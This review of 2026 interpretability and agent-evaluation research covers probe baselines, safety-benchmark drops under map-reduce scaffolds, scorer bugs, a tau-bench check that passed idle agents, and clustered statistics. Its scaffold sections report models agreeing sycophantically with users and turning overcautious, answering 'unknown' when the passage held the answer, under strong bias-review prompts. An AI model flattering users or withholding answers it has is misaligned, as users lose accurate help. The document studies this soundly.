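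Even with the closer control, the planes differed in activation strength and number of active features as well as in meaning, because the procedure selected the strongest usable pair of active features but chose the inactive feature in a mixed plane at random. In a diagnostic added after the results, other distortions of the transported frame accounted for about 40% of the variation in the gap. Richards therefore does not claim that meaning reduces holonomy, and proposes comparing the strongest pair with weaker pairs of active features next.

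### What the text already reveals

A deterministic model computes its activations from the prompt, so a probe may recover only what a simple rule could find in the text. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) asked whether a model's activations contain the path it decides not to take. Gemma 4 31B received the rules of small symbolic mazes and had to choose action A or B. It chose correctly in all 60 short mazes in a preliminary test and in 48 of 60 long ones.

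The first plan was to probe for the last state on the unchosen path. Before measuring any activations, Sion found that in all 300 pilot mazes this state had the lowest reward printed in the prompt. Sion switched to the second state on the unchosen path, which the probe had to pick from six candidates. Each maze had a twin with a different unchosen path, and a pair counted as a success only if the probe was right in both mazes. Independent guesses would succeed in 1 in 36 pairs, or 2.8%.

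The registered criterion required the probe to beat four baselines on a sealed test set that Sion evaluated once. The test used 293 pairs from 200 families of related mazes.

| Method | Pairs with both answers right | Did the probe beat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 2.0% | – |
| Probe on the average embedding of the prompt | 0.0% | Yes |
| Probe trained on permuted targets | 2.0% | No |
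| Elimination of other states on the paths | About 2.0% | No |
| Seven text features plus the model's choice of A or B | 19.5% | No |

The last baseline uses no activations and does not trace paths through the maze, yet it beat the probe by 17.4 points (95% confidence interval 12.9 to 22.0). It also receives the model's choice, so it is not purely a text baseline. If Sion had compared the probe only with chance, a score of 10% would have seemed like a real finding.

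Sion then explored the development data with a better probe, which got 68.8% of pairs right. But each maze had only two states at that depth, one on each path. A control that identified the state on the chosen path and then picked the other one scored 81.8%. More data could not have solved this problem, because a probe could succeed at the task even if the model represented only the path it took.

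The same issue arises when people use interpretability tools to explain behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, a project in Anthropic's fellows programme, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) compared three such tools with a transcript. They collected unexpected behaviours, such as a coding error that misleading parameter names might have caused. For each one, they edited the prompt, sampled 30 new responses and measured whether the behaviour became more or less common.

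Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. In one condition it saw only the transcript. In the others it could also make five queries to a sparse autoencoder or to one of two tools that describe activations in words. None of the tools improved its predictions. One tool provided a useful clue in the coding error example, but elsewhere the outputs missed the relevant information or were misleading. They usually described the suspected cause and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but almost never the connection between them.

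The post mentions no pre-registration, but Karvonen and colleagues varied the settings, tested two target models and three families of predictor, and tried several times to improve the tools' results. That flexibility gave the tools extra chances to succeed, which makes the negative result more convincing. That result may not extend to Anthropic's use of these tools in its published model evaluations, where the behaviours are more sophisticated and the question is often what the model believed. But most of those case studies include no transcript-only comparison, so readers cannot tell how much the tools contributed. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive.

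### Changing a single token

A low probe score is also hard to interpret alone, because a probe can miss information that is present. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) made ten copies of each arithmetic word problem, changing only the last digit of one number. In four models, an ordinary probe at the end of the prompt identified the digit with an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.27, where chance is 0.10. When Shalev Merin subtracted the average activation of the ten copies, which removes everything they share, average accuracy rose to at least 0.79 in every model. The best ordinary probe reached only 0.52, even with 45,249 training questions.

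One possible explanation was that the digit's directions were unusually crowded. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, activations varied 15 to 24 times as much between questions along these directions as along an average one. Several null models counted against this explanation. Directions fitted to shuffled digit labels were about as crowded as the digit's. In a pre-registered test, Shalev Merin made two further sets of ten copies. In one set, a different random word replaced the digit in each copy. In the other, each copy kept the digit but added different random noise to its embedding.

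| Change | Crowding relative to the digit | Ordinary probe | Probe after subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another digit | 1.00 | 0.12–0.14 | 0.75–0.98 |
| Random word | 0.89 | 0.24–0.74 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Random noise | 1.07 | 0.11–0.15 | 0.76–0.99 |

Almost any change to the question falls along busy directions, so crowding is not specific to digits. The digit was hard to find because it made only a small change. In Ouro-2.6B, a larger looped model, the random words fell along much quieter directions, so both size and crowding may matter in that model.

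The last column shows that the probe could distinguish ten noise vectors about as well as ten digits, so much of the apparent digit signal would appear with any consistent change to that token. The digit does reach the end of the prompt, but the high scores do not show that the model represents it there as a quantity. The probe's mistakes were no closer to the right digit than random guesses.

Shalev Merin found that even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence left a readable trace. A probe that can predict an intermediate value such as a + b may therefore be combining separate traces of a and b, rather than reading a sum the model has computed. The appropriate baseline is the score a probe could achieve from those two numbers alone.

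### Positive controls and working baselines

After the registered test failed, Sion checked whether the probe could identify a state that the prompt explicitly linked to the chosen action. The probe could not do this reliably either. The registered verdict stands, but it mostly reflects the probe's inability to recognise the labels and provides little evidence about whether Gemma represents the other path.

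Sion redesigned the task so that the unchosen path had two possible continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, with the two swapped in the twin maze. This time, as a control, the probe first had to identify a state on the chosen path from twelve candidates with at least 80% accuracy. The first version reached 39.9%, so Sion classified its result on the unchosen path as inconclusive. With more training data and a different layer, accuracy on the control rose to 88.6%. The probe then identified the rewarded continuation of the unchosen path with 52.1% accuracy, where chance is 50% (p = 0.18).

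That result is more informative than the registered one, although it is exploratory and applies only to this kind of probe. Sion did not run a confirmatory test, because even with 600 families it would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting a 2-point effect.

The redesign also exposed an error in the null model. Sion had planned to compare the share of pairs with both answers right against 25%, which assumes the two guesses are independent. But the right answer always switches between twins, so a probe whose guesses also always switch gets both right or both wrong, and reaches 50% without any information. In simulations of this case, the original rule produced a false positive every time. Before collecting data, Sion replaced it with a test of single-maze accuracy that accounts for the dependence between guesses.

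Shalev Merin tested whether a model had computed a sum or difference by checking whether a + b was easier for a probe to decode on addition problems and a − b on subtraction problems. The test failed its positive control. It did not detect this difference one token before Qwen2.5-7B wrote down such a value, when the model must already have had it. An exploratory check traced the failure to the probe's ability to predict even random functions of the two numbers almost perfectly, which left no room for accuracy to differ.

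The replacement statistic compares how much of the variation in the activations each value explains. Shalev Merin set its threshold using 420 simulated datasets in which the inputs were mixed but nothing had been computed. He then froze the statistic and tried it on new cases. It detected the value in two models and gave no false positives in 420 fresh simulations. In small networks trained for the purpose, however, it also responded at positions where the value was present but had no effect on the answer.

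A further control tests whether a model uses the information that a probe finds in its activations, which the probe alone cannot show. To complete "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", a model has to work out the country without writing it. Shalev Merin could identify the country from the activations at the last token of the prompt with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00 from layer 12 on, but swapping those activations between two prompts, up to layer 20, did not change the answer. At the city's name, swapping only the directions that represent the country changed the answer to the other prompt's capital in 79% of pairs.

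Baselines need their own check, because any method can beat a broken one. Mayner therefore declared in advance that coactivation would count as a working baseline only if it could separate same-mechanism pairs from different-mechanism pairs with an AUROC of at least 0.60. On the published networks, its AUROC was 0.997. On a separate benchmark of 27 artificial decompositions, Fisher cosine appeared to beat coactivation by 0.361 to −0.001, but coactivation's AUROC was only 0.474, so this did not count as a win under the rule. The benchmark still works as a positive control for Fisher cosine, because it shows that the method can recover some structure, so a simple coding error is less likely to explain its failure elsewhere.

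### Recording the status of each analysis

"Pre-registered" is too simple a description for a project with this many controls. These rows are a selection from Shalev Merin's table, which lists the status and outcome of every analysis.

| Analysis | Status | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Digit after subtracting the average, Ouro-1.4B | Exploratory, with the rule in the code before the data | Present |
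| The same in Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pre-registered | Replicated |
| First measurement of crowding | Post hoc, with the rule written before the run | Differences between questions swamp the digit |
| Crowding compared with random words and noise | Pre-registered | Not specific to digits |
| Unwritten sum, first study | Pre-registered | Unclear: 0.118 against a threshold of 0.15 |
| Unwritten sum, second study | Pre-registered, with the threshold set after the first study | Passed: 0.075 against a threshold of 0.025 |
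| New control for the operation test | Pre-registered after the first controls' results, with the statistic frozen | Passed |

"Pre-registered" here means that Shalev Merin saved the thresholds in the project's version history before the run, which is closer to fixing them privately than to depositing them with an outside registry.

The two studies of the unwritten sum show why the extra detail is useful. Both used problems with the answer a + b − c and measured the margin by which a + b was easier to find than the best competing combination. The second study's margin was half of what the first study had required, and the study passed only because its threshold was a sixth of the first study's. A reader who saw only "pre-registered" and "passed" would take the second study for a straightforward confirmation.

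A third study changed some of the additions to subtractions. In Ouro-1.4B, the corrected operation test detected a trace that followed the change, but the trace accounted for less than 1% of the remaining variation. Swapping the trace between problems changed the answer in 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random substitution, so Shalev Merin leaves open whether the model uses it.

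## Format, scaffold and environment controls in agent evaluations

Researchers can check whether a scaffold or environment is responsible for an agent's score by asking the same question in another answer format, repairing one feature of the scaffold, or varying the documents and simulated users the agent deals with. Gringras used the first two controls to find out why one scaffold lowered safety scores.

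### Six models in four configurations

Gringras tested Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.2 on the same 2,617 questions in four configurations:

- **Direct:** the model received the question in a single call.
- **ReAct:** the model could reason in steps and use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt.
- **Critic:** a second call to the same model criticised the answer, and the model could then revise it once.
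- **Map-reduce:** one call split the question, "worker" calls answered the parts, and a "reducer" call combined them.

The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests social bias with questions about short passages. When a passage does not contain the answer, the model should reply that it cannot tell. TruthfulQA tests whether the model repeats common misconceptions. A sycophancy benchmark tests whether it agrees with an opinion just because the user holds it. These three are multiple-choice, and code extracted the chosen letter. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which mix harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful. A language model judged whether each answer to these requests was a refusal.

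The full design gives 62,808 records. Gringras excluded 2,696 of them, leaving 60,112. The excluded records were 2,000 sycophancy answers that had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, 625 empty responses, 66 GPT-5.2 records with the wrong prompt and 5 answers that the judge could not score.

Models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time in the direct configuration, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The rate fell 7.3 points under map-reduce (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). ReAct and the critic stayed within the 2-point margin that the registration had defined as practically equivalent.

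The effects varied widely around the average. Map-reduce lowered the score by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA and by 8 to 9 on BBQ, but raised it by 8.4 on XSTest and OR-Bench. On the sycophancy questions, the pooled score rose by only 0.4 points because models moved in opposite directions. Opus resisted the user's opinion in 49.0% of direct answers and 32.2% of map-reduce answers, while Llama 4 went from 11.0% to 29.8%.

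### Answer options that never reached the workers

Map-reduce hurt most on two multiple-choice benchmarks, which suggested that the scaffold was losing part of the question. Gringras recorded what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs. Answer-option markers such as "(A)" appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the call that split the question, 75 of the 150 inputs to the reducer, and only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. A worker might therefore name a person on a BBQ question without having received the option "not answerable", and the reducer would then have to choose an option based on that answer.

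As a control, Gringras added the answer options to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them, and reran 100 TruthfulQA and 100 BBQ questions on five models. The share of the loss recovered is the improvement from restoring the options divided by the original loss.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Loss recovered (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
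| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 90.6% (75.0 to 103.4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 65.6% (47.8 to 82.4) |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 62.9% (34.9 to 90.0) |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40.0% (3.6 to 66.7) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% (interval unstable) |

Restoring the options recovered a net 103 of the 173 lost answers across the five models, or about 60%. The figures for individual models are much less certain. Llama 4 had lost only 15 answers (7.5 percentage points), and the confidence interval for its change after the options were restored runs from −6 to +6 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a further loss to recovery of most of the original one.

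Gringras argues that the comparison cannot show that format caused the recovered share of the loss and worse reasoning caused the rest, because the repair changed the workers' prompts in more than one way. The new instruction could help or harm by itself, and showing workers the options may also change how they reason about their sub-questions. The unrecovered loss could also come from the way the model divided the question, the reducer's prompt or the added instruction. The control covers only two of the four benchmarks, so it cannot show how the pooled 7.3 points divide between format and reasoning.

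To test the effect of instructions inside a scaffold, Gringras also ran all six models through four-call chains that differed only in how strongly they asked for a review. The mildest chain changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. The strongest request to look for bias lowered it in all six, by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral), mainly because the models became too cautious. When the passage contained the answer, the share of "unknown" responses rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. On TruthfulQA, a strong request to look for misconceptions raised accuracy in every model. Because every chain had four calls, the number of calls cannot explain these changes. A scaffold's wording can therefore harm results as much as missing options.

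Two smaller comparisons make it more plausible that lost content was the main problem. When Gringras asked five models to reason at length without splitting the question, accuracy changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points. Map-reduce lowered it by 5.5 to 30.0 points on the same 200 questions. In a test of 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, a map-reduce chain built in LangChain, a popular agent framework, lowered accuracy by 4 points, compared with 28 for Gringras's own version. The LangChain workers also received the original question, but the two implementations differ in other ways, and 50 questions are too few for a precise estimate.

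### The same questions in two formats

The missing options raised the broader question of how much safety scores depend on the multiple-choice format. In the frozen follow-up experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. As controls, the experiment included two tests with no safety content, MMLU (general knowledge) and a set of factual questions about AI.

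| Benchmark | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The two formats also had different scorers. Code compared the chosen letter with the answer key, and a language model judged the open-ended answers. A lenient judge could produce a higher open-ended score even if the tested model gave equivalent answers in both formats, so the score differences reflect both the format and the scorer.

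The drop on MMLU does not rule out a lenient judge, because the judge followed a separate rubric for each benchmark and could have been lenient on bias and strict on general knowledge. Three of the MMLU questions also had wording that made sense only with the options present. Excluding those three questions shrinks the difference in the direct configuration from 8.8 points to 6.0. There were only 10 factual questions, and the interval for them, from −16 to +15 points, is too wide to show whether the judge was lenient.

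Gringras checked whether length could explain the large sycophancy difference. Sycophantic and independent open-ended answers had nearly identical average lengths. A language model also reviewed 30 open-ended BBQ answers and found no sign of leniency. Gringras acknowledges that a blinded human re-score would be a stronger check.

The format also changed which model resisted sycophancy most often. GPT-5.2 led in multiple choice (57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus), but Opus led in open-ended answers (75.0%, against 60.0%). A judge that was equally lenient towards every model probably wouldn't cause this reversal, but one that preferred Opus's style could.

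The experiment also included a scaffold in which three workers each received the full question before a final call combined their answers. Models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 in multiple choice with and without this scaffold. In the open-ended format, they gave 837 with it and 843 without. Combining several answers therefore did little harm overall when every worker saw the whole question. But this scaffold never removed the answer options, so these results don't measure how much of the original drop came from removing them.

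### Scorers that created findings

Gringras found a large scoring error while testing agent frameworks. When the scorer could not find a marked answer, it searched the response for any standalone capital letter. If a response began "I can determine that...", the scorer recorded the pronoun "I" as the chosen option. Responses from OpenAI's Agents SDK averaged 765 characters and often triggered the error, whereas those from a rival framework, CrewAI, were usually a single letter. This produced a 48-point gap between the frameworks on the factual questions. Once the scorer accepted only valid option letters, the gap fell to 15 points, and Gringras attributes this remaining gap to response formatting too.

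In the same tests, the code that loaded the BBQ questions left out the answer options, which made it look as if no model ever chose "unknown". Both false findings had plausible explanations, and Gringras discovered they were false only by reading prompts and responses. A specification curve, which reruns an analysis in many ways, had not revealed the 48-point error because every version used the same wrong scores. Neither bug affected the main study, which checked each extracted letter against the permitted options.

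In the main study, Gringras had registered a language model as the judge for XSTest and OR-Bench, but an earlier version of the paper used a classifier that looked for typical refusal phrases. The classifier tended to score long explanations as partial compliance. It agreed poorly with the judge, with a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Gringras compared the two scorers on five exploratory findings and concludes that the classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of them:

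- A 28.6-point fall in exact agreement disappeared under the judge.
- A 14.2-point decrease for DeepSeek on borderline requests became a 3.6-point increase.
- The estimated rate at which information leaked through the scaffold's partial calls fell from 39.3% to 4.4%.
- An apparent division of the models into three safety types held only for clear-cut requests.

The fifth finding, that map-reduce reduced unnecessary refusals, was similar under both scorers (15.3 and 13.7 points).

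Because the registration named the judge, Gringras had a reason to prefer it that did not depend on the results, though this does not make the judge correct. A second judge, Opus 4.6, agreed well with the registered judge (kappa 0.857), but GPT-5.2 agreed only moderately on a sample of 50 responses (kappa 0.493).

Unreadable answers could have distorted the map-reduce comparison too. In the main multiple-choice data, the scorer failed to read 5.7% of Opus's answers under map-reduce and 0.3% of its direct answers, and counted them as unsafe. Excluding unreadable answers reduces the drop for Opus from 14.7 points to 10.7, but increases it for DeepSeek from 23.1 to 25.0, so they do not explain the overall pattern.

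### Which parts were registered

| Part of the study | Records | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Main scaffold comparison | 60,112 | Pre-registered, with the sycophancy benchmark added in an addendum |
| Scaffolds on factual questions about AI | 12,000 | Pre-registered, but originally as the sycophancy test |
| Strength of review instructions | 14,400 | Pre-registered separately, but reported without the registered tests |
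| Multiple-choice and open-ended comparison | 4,400 | Exploratory, with the design frozen before data collection |
| Restored answer options | 200 questions on each of five models | Not listed as registered, so best treated as exploratory |
| Comparison of scorers on five findings | – | Exploratory |

The second row records an unusual mistake in which Gringras registered factual questions, such as whether the model uses self-attention, as a test of sycophancy. Gringras then replaced them with real sycophancy questions and kept the originals as a control.

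The paper lists several other deviations from the main registration. Gringras added Mistral as a sixth model before unblinding, and replaced the planned mixed model with a logistic regression that groups answers to the same question. The specification curve has 18 main and 384 exploratory versions instead of the planned 1,000 to 2,000. The main analysis uses only short prompts, a choice the registration had left open.

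A configuration error may be more serious for the headline claim. The plan allowed scaffolds 2,048 output tokens per call, but they received 1,024, the same as the direct configuration. A limit that cuts off long answers could make a scaffold look unsafe. In the available logs for Gemini's multiple-choice answers, only 1.6% of final calls came close to the limit. This is only limited reassurance, because Gemini was one of the two models whose overall score did not drop with map-reduce.

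The study of review instructions departed furthest from its plan. Gringras had promised new questions, but all 600 also appear in the main study. The analysis includes errors that the plan would have excluded, and Gringras presents the results as descriptive.

The headline effect was robust to these choices and was negative in all 18 versions of the main analysis. The drop was 7.4 points without GPT-5.2, whose randomness setting could not be fixed, and 5.6 points without Opus, which had helped to write the evaluation code. Only one of the four registered predictions about individual benchmarks succeeded. As predicted, the critic reduced sycophancy, by 2.1 points. Gringras had expected no scaffold to affect TruthfulQA and had included it partly as a control, but TruthfulQA showed the largest drop under map-reduce.

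### An earlier account and the October 2026 version

Gringras had already described the study on a project page and in an early 2026 blog post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. Several claims had become weaker by the paper's 1 October 2026 version.

| | Earlier account | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the main analysis | 62,808 | 60,112 |
| Drop under map-reduce | 7.3 points | 7.3 points |
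| Loss recovered by restoring options | 40–89% | 40–91% in four models, none in Llama 4 |
| BBQ, open-ended minus multiple choice | +16.2 points | +4.8 points |
| Status of the format experiment | Pre-registered and confirmatory | Exploratory, with a frozen design |
| Findings the keyword classifier would have changed | Five | Four of five |
| Effect of the critic on unnecessary refusals | Decrease | Slight increase, not significant |
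| Reliability of a combined safety score | 0.000 (0.000 to 0.752) | 0.251 (0.000 to 0.879) |

The explanation for the main estimate changed, though the estimate itself stayed the same. The blog post concluded that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding", and the project page attributed 40–89% of the drop to disrupted formatting. In October, Gringras called missing options a plausible explanation for part of the drop and said the study could not separate format from reasoning.

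The evidence about format also became weaker. In the blog post, Gringras presented 18 falsification tests as part of a separately pre-registered experiment and reported no failures. The October version no longer treats them as registered tests. It notes that a model carried out the audits of the open-ended scoring without independent human review, and that there is no time-stamped record of when their criteria were set. The change in the BBQ result comes entirely from the multiple-choice score, which rose from 83.0% to 94.3%, while the open-ended score stayed at 99.2%.

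Reliability here is a coefficient between 0 and 1 that estimates how far the differences between models' average scores would persist with other benchmarks and scaffolds. At 0, a model's position in the combined ranking would depend only on which tests were chosen. In the blog post, Gringras claimed that no combined score could have non-zero reliability and that rankings reversed completely between benchmarks. That was too strong even then, because the interval for reliability reached 0.752.

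The estimate changed because of the exclusions. The earlier data included 2,000 sycophancy answers from the wrong Gemini model, which had resisted the user's opinion only 6% of the time. Removing them left Gemini without a sycophancy score, so Gringras calculated reliability from the other five models. The same calculation on the data before exclusions still gives 0.00, while leaving out the sycophancy benchmark gives 0.58. With so few models and benchmarks, the coefficient can be anywhere from useless to very good. In the October version, Gringras therefore claims only that the data do not justify basing a deployment decision on one combined score. He still advises reporting each benchmark separately, but now because reliability is uncertain rather than because it has been shown to be zero.

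### The language of the user and the environment

Many agent benchmarks include a simulated user and a set of documents with instructions for the agent. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, varied both on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer and the agent uses tools to change records in a database. The pre-registered design combined 30 retail tasks, two user languages (English and Chinese), six models as the simulated user, four agents and three repetitions, for a total of 4,320 episodes.

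Chen had to correct the scores before interpreting the effect of language. The benchmark measures an agent's success by comparing the final database with the one that a reference solution would produce. To build the reference version, its scoring function resets the database and runs the reference solution, but never restores the agent's version. This causes no problem in the benchmark's own software, which uses the first result and does not read the database again. Chen's software scored each episode a second time after it had ended, and so compared the reference solution with itself, which meant that an agent that only said goodbye could pass the database check.

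Chen could not reproduce the episodes exactly through the models' services, so the study replayed the agents' recorded tool calls on a clean database. All 33,402 tool responses matched the originals. The corrected success rate was 65.5%, down from 94.3%, and the drop ranged from 24.0 to 33.6 points across agents. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first place to third, behind Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-Max. The correction is post hoc, but it follows the benchmark's definition of success and leaves little room to choose a favourable result.

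With the corrected scores, Chen found no clear effect of the user's language on overall success. But one agent sometimes stopped making progress and sent a run of nearly empty replies, which Chen calls a collapse. On retail tasks, this happened in 6.48% of episodes with an English-speaking user and 13.15% with a Chinese-speaking one. In a later experiment with 1,200 airline episodes, the rates were 9.67% in English and 4.33% in Chinese.

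The two effects differ by 12.00 points (95% confidence interval 7.67 to 16.33), so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. Chen had specified in advance that a failure to generalise would restrict the claim to retail tasks, and withdrew the broader claim that Chinese makes an agent better or worse. The airline tasks also differed from the retail tasks in difficulty and available tools, so the experiment cannot show what caused the reversal.

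Chen also translated the agent's environment, which consists of its policy document, tool descriptions and error messages. This confounds language with length, because the Chinese policy has 36% as many characters as the English one, the tool descriptions 66% and the error messages 30%. The registered design therefore included an environment in which redundant text padded the Chinese prompt to the English length. In a further experiment, Chen translated one type of text at a time.

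| Environment | Collapse rate | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All in English | 9.81% | – |
| All in Chinese | 1.76% | +5.56 |
| All in Chinese, padded to the English length | 1.30% | +5.80 |
| Only tool descriptions in Chinese | 0.65% | +9.63 |
| Only policy in Chinese | 2.59% | +5.09 |
| Only error messages in Chinese | 4.54% | +5.19 |

Padding the prompts lowered the collapse rate by 0.46 points (95% confidence interval −1.39 to +0.56). If shorter prompts had prevented the collapses, padding should have raised the rate. This is good evidence that total length does not explain the effect of translating the whole environment. It is weaker evidence for the individual documents, because Chen did not pad those separately.

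The one-at-a-time results also failed to support Chen's registered prediction that the error messages would matter most. Chen had expected this because earlier collapses seemed to begin when a tool returned an error, but translating the messages had the smallest effect on the collapse rate. Chen does not treat the order of the three effects as established, because the English baseline and the fully Chinese version came from earlier runs and the provider may have changed the model in between. All of these collapse results come from a single agent. Chen planned to add an agent from another company to the airline experiment, but dropped it under a registered stopping rule after it never collapsed in 120 pilot episodes.

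### A disagreement rate that chance could explain

A final score does not show which of an agent's actions caused it to fail, so some evaluations ask a language model to read the transcript and identify the step most to blame. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these judgments identify causes. The agents had to find which files in a software project needed changing to fix a reported problem.

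To estimate the effect of individual steps, He and colleagues restarted runs from selected points and compared how the continuations turned out. They then checked whether the step with the most harmful estimated effect was the one the judge blamed. The rate of disagreement, their pre-registered criterion, was 97.1%. At first sight, this is strong evidence that the judge fails to identify causes.

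Two methods that choose from a long list will usually disagree even if neither is informative. A run had roughly twenty steps, and a rule that picked one at random would have matched the judge only 5.3% of the time, a disagreement rate of 94.7%. The causal estimates were also too noisy to serve as a standard. Of 190 estimated effects, 5.3% were significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce, and none remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers therefore withdrew the criterion as evidence against the judge. Although it had been registered, nobody could have learned much from it without first calculating the result expected under a null model.

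The replacement test by He and colleagues needs no estimate of the true cause. It kept the judge and its instructions the same and changed only whether the judge's input included what happened after the step being assessed. With later steps included, the judge identified a later step as the cause than it did without them in 59 of 70 runs, the same step in 10 and an earlier one in 1. The average shift was 0.537 of the length of the run (95% confidence interval 0.459 to 0.610). Two other judge models showed similar shifts on a subset of 23 runs.

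When the judge could see the whole transcript, it also tended to choose steps that opened or revealed one of the correct files. These steps made up 90.0% of its choices but only 41.3% of all steps. He et al. conclude that the judge picks steps that look relevant in hindsight. The main text does not describe the visibility test as pre-registered, so it is safest to treat it as post hoc. The test shows that later information changes where the judge places blame, but without a reliable causal estimate it cannot show which verdict is correct.

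## Clustered data, multiple tests and equivalence margins

The expense-report team calculated that 8,000 jobs per prompt would give a margin of about 1.5 points, provided the jobs were independent. Agent evaluations often break that condition because researchers run a small set of tasks many times. If a receipt is hard to read, the agent will probably stumble over it in every run, so the tenth run of that job adds little to the first nine. Statisticians call such a group of related observations a cluster and measure its cost with the design effect:

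design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of runs per task and r is the correlation between runs of the same task. Each run counts as one independent observation if r is 0, while all the runs of a task together count as one if r is 1.

Suppose the team has 20 jobs and runs each 10 times, with r = 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 200 runs carry about as much information as 200 / 5.5 ≈ 36 independent runs. The standard error grows by a factor of √5.5 ≈ 2.35. A difference that seemed to be 2.4 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.016) is actually about 1.0 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.31).

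The team needs more tasks, because repeating the existing ones would add little information. Repeated runs of one task provide at most as much information as 1/r independent runs, which is two in this example. Twenty tasks therefore cannot provide more information than 40 independent runs, and the team already has the equivalent of 36.

If the team runs both prompts on the same jobs, some of the shared difficulty cancels out. The relevant r is then the correlation between the score differences within a job, which may be much lower than the correlation between the scores.

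### How much repeated runs overlap

The correlation varies widely between benchmarks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measured it with 64 trials per question and found about 0.70 on FRAMES, a test of retrieval and reasoning, and 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest level of GAIA, which tests several agent skills at once. By the formula, 64 trials of one question are equivalent to about 1.4 independent trials on FRAMES and 3.2 on GAIA.

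Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. The median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.744, which implies that confidence intervals from pooled runs are too narrow by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.744) ≈ 2. With clustered intervals, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable. The analysis is post hoc because the researchers reframed results they had already reported in an earlier version.

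The right interval depends on the question. Zhou and colleagues point out that a reader who cares only about these 99 problems can ignore the luck involved in choosing them. For that reader, the pooled interval is about twice as wide as it should be. But most headline claims are about a model's general ability, so the clustered interval is the right one for them.

The simplest remedy is to average the runs of each task and treat the averages as the data, as *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends. A mathematics test with 30 questions then gives 30 data points, even if the model takes it ten times. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which use the data to account for correlation between scores in the same group. They also work for groups of different questions, such as several about one passage. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty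 by repeatedly resampling the data, can draw whole tasks instead of single runs.

*GYROval* (2026) cites a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters for these methods and warns that with 11 to 20, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8–12%. The team's 20 jobs fall in that range, so even its clustered result could be too optimistic.

Large effects often remain significant after clustering. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) had language models answer 116 survey questions while playing people with up to 2,700 biographies. Each answer shares its question with some answers and its biography with others, so the researchers clustered by both. The effect of the person's ideology remained significant, but several small effects of race and age did not. The estimates did not change, because clustering affects only their uncertainty. The paper cites no dated plan for this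 check, so it is safest to treat the check as post hoc.

### Two intervals from the same data

The choice of confidence interval can decide a borderline result. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested whether coding agents with a file of coding rules break those rules more often as a task goes on. Automated checks flagged 2.18 more problems per 100 added lines at the third step than at the first. An ordinary bootstrap gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.11 to 4.93, which excludes zero and would have supported the hypothesis. But a bootstrap that resampled whole repositories gave an interval of −0.08 to 4.96, which includes zero.

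The two intervals are almost the same, so neither is a good basis for a confident claim. But a researcher free to choose between them could have reported either outcome. Dhuri had registered the clustered interval as the deciding one, so reported the result as inconclusive.

### Correcting for several tests

Running several tests raises the chance of a false positive. With four independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance at or below 5% by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection but rejects more false null hypotheses.

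To apply the Holm correction, the team sorts its p-values from smallest to largest. With four tests, it compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and finally 0.05. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold and treats that result and all the remaining ones as non-significant.

| p-value | Holm threshold | Result | Holm-adjusted p | Bonferroni-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
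| 0.004 | 0.0125 | Significant | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 0.015 | 0.0167 | Significant | 0.045 | 0.060 |
| 0.030 | 0.0250 | Not significant, so the team stops | 0.060 | 0.120 |
| 0.040 | 0.0500 | Not significant | 0.060 | 0.160 |

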